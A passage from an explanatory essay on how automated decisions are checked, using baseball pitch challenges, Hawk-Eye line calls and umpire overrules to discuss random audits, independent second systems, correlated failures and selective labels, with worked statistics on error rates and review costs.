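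Pipping-Gamón and colleagues also let the penalty for losing a challenge vary during the game, since a challenge is worth less when few calls remain. They developed a policy on games from the first half of the season and tested it on 983 later games, where it recovered an estimated 0.536 runs per game, compared with 0.452 for the players' actual decisions. The policy challenged more often than the players and won a smaller share of its challenges. The players evidently already understood, at least partly, that challenges lose value late in the game, because their success rate fell from 61% in the first three innings to 40% in the ninth.

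The same reasoning applies to complaints about any automatic decision. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, a complaint is worth reviewing whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. A company that received 100 complaints, 20 of them right, would spend 500 on reviews and correct errors costing 2,000, so it shouldn't discourage complaints even if most of them fail.

Challenges can also change how the original decision-maker behaves. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million calls by baseball umpires from 2015 to 2026. In 2026, umpires moved closer to the machine's strike zone than expected from earlier trends. After the machine overturned a call, they adjusted similar calls, but the effect did not consistently last into the next game. The league introduced challenges and a new definition of the zone at the same time, so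 the general shift could be due to either.

### What 300 clean audits prove

An auditor doesn't need anybody to notice an error. Suppose a company draws 300 automatic decisions at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a result would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. One error among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

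The same audit provides almost no information about a type of case that makes up one in 10,000 decisions. The sample has a 97% chance of containing no such case, so the system could get every one of them wrong and still pass. The company would need to sample about 30,000 decisions for a 95% chance of finding one. To show that the error rate within this type was below 1%, it would need 300 examples of it with no errors, which would take about 3 million random decisions to collect.

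A company that knows about the rare type can search its records for examples or create test cases. If nobody has thought of that type, a challenge is more likely to reveal it than a random audit of ordinary size.

Audits are better at detecting a general rise in errors. In the threshold example, the unfamiliar inputs raised errors from 8 to 28 among 800 automatic decisions. If the system made that many decisions every day, auditing 40 of them would cost 200 a day. After ten days, the auditors would have found about 14 errors instead of the expected 4, which is strong evidence of a problem. But they would have caught only about one of the 20 unfamiliar inputs each day, so the company would still have to find the cause and fix it.

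The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error. When errors are rare, people miss a larger share of them, as the mammogram experiment showed. If auditors miss 30% of errors, a clean audit of 300 decisions shows only that the error rate is below about 1.4%. Auditors should also decide each case before seeing the machine's answer, to avoid automation bias.

### Disagreement with an independent system

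A second system can check every decision, including those that nobody would challenge. If 20 of 1,000 automatic yes-or-no decisions are wrong, a second system that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, will disagree with 19 of the wrong decisions and 49 of the right ones. Reviewing all 68 would cost 340 and prevent errors costing 1,900, assuming the reviewers are always right.

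If the second system makes the same mistake in 15 of the 20 cases, it can catch at most five errors. The company would then spend 270 reviewing 54 cases to save 500, and running the second system might use up the remaining 230.

Several signals may come from a single source. *US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls* (Dickson, 2026) describes how Hawk-Eye's "out" decision triggers the spoken call, a light on the umpire's chair and, on the two largest courts, new red lights on the net posts. The umpire's panel also flashes green when a close ball is in, which the tournament referee calls "confirmation". These lights help people who can't hear the call, but they add no evidence that the call is right.

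Hawk-Eye also supplies the tournament's video review. A video can still reveal a wrong line call, because people can see where the ball landed. But a shared supplier makes it more likely that both systems will fail together. On Court 5, the line call and the replay went wrong on the same point, which may have been a coincidence or caused by a common fault.

An umpire who watches the ball is a more independent check. During a doubles match at Delray Beach in 2021, the system called a ball out and the umpire, Fergus Murphy, overruled it. Open Court quotes a spectator who said Murphy then radioed the operators to make sure they had set the system for doubles, which uses a wider court. If it was set for singles, it judged the ball against the wrong line, and Murphy could tell because he knew the match was doubles.

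This check works only if umpires are ready to disagree. Several told Open Court that they had lost the habit of overruling calls because the electronic system's calls almost never needed it. In the 2024 Cincinnati match, the umpire admitted to Fritz that he had thought the ball was out, but he hadn't called it. Organisers could have umpires record their own view of some close balls before the light on their chair comes on. This would keep them in practice and measure how often they disagree with the system.

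### When only some decisions get checked

Challenges and low-confidence reviews create a problem known as selective labels. Developers learn the right answer only for the cases somebody checks, and those cases are not typical. In the 983 baseball games that Pipping-Gamón and colleagues used for testing, players challenged 4,516 of 143,126 eligible calls, and the machine overturned 2,468. That is 55% of the challenged calls but 1.7% of all eligible calls. The 55% greatly overstates how often umpires are wrong, because players choose calls that look wrong, while the 1.7% understates it, because players leave many wrong calls unchallenged.

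Lee and colleagues point out that a player may leave a call unchallenged because they agree with it, missed the error or want to save the challenge. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues could estimate which unchallenged calls were wrong because cameras had tracked those pitches too, but most classifiers have no comparable record of the right answer.

Even a review may not settle whether a decision was correct. In baseball's older video reviews, which cover decisions such as whether a runner was safe, officials upheld 610 calls in 2026. KSL reports that they confirmed 243 and let the other 367 stand because they lacked clear and convincing evidence. A developer who recorded all 610 as correct would add 367 uncertain labels to the data.

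Selective labels can keep a threshold too low. In the threshold example, suppose conditions change and 60 of the 800 automatic decisions (7.5%) are now wrong. Review is worthwhile when more than 5% of a group of cases are wrong, so a person should review all 800. But people complain about only 9 of the 60 errors. Developers who assume every other decision was right will measure an error rate of 1.1% and leave the threshold where it is.

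Retraining on those records would add the 51 unnoticed errors to the training data as correct examples, teaching the new model to repeat them. Training only on cases that people had reviewed would avoid these false labels, but most of those cases would be ones that were difficult for the old model, and almost none would be its confident errors.

A random audit provides the missing labels. If auditors check 5% of the 800 automatic decisions, they will look at 40 and find about three errors. Each of those represents 20 decisions, which gives an estimate of 60 errors. In general, developers can estimate the total number of errors by giving each one they find a weight of $1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability that somebody would check that case:

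$$\text{estimated errors} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

People review all 200 low-confidence cases, so each error there has a weight of 1. The same weights can also keep difficult cases from dominating the data used in retraining. A single day's audit is too small to rely on because it could easily find anywhere from zero to six errors. After ten days, 30 errors among 400 audited decisions would put the error rate between about 5% and 10%.

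Complaints can't replace the random sample in this formula, because nobody knows the probability that a given person will complain. That probability may be zero for someone who never learns that a classifier made the decision.

Sometimes the decision prevents anyone from learning the right answer. A bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, and an auditor who rereads the application can only guess. The bank could approve a small random share of the applications its model would reject and record which borrowers repay, but it would have to accept the losses on those who don't.
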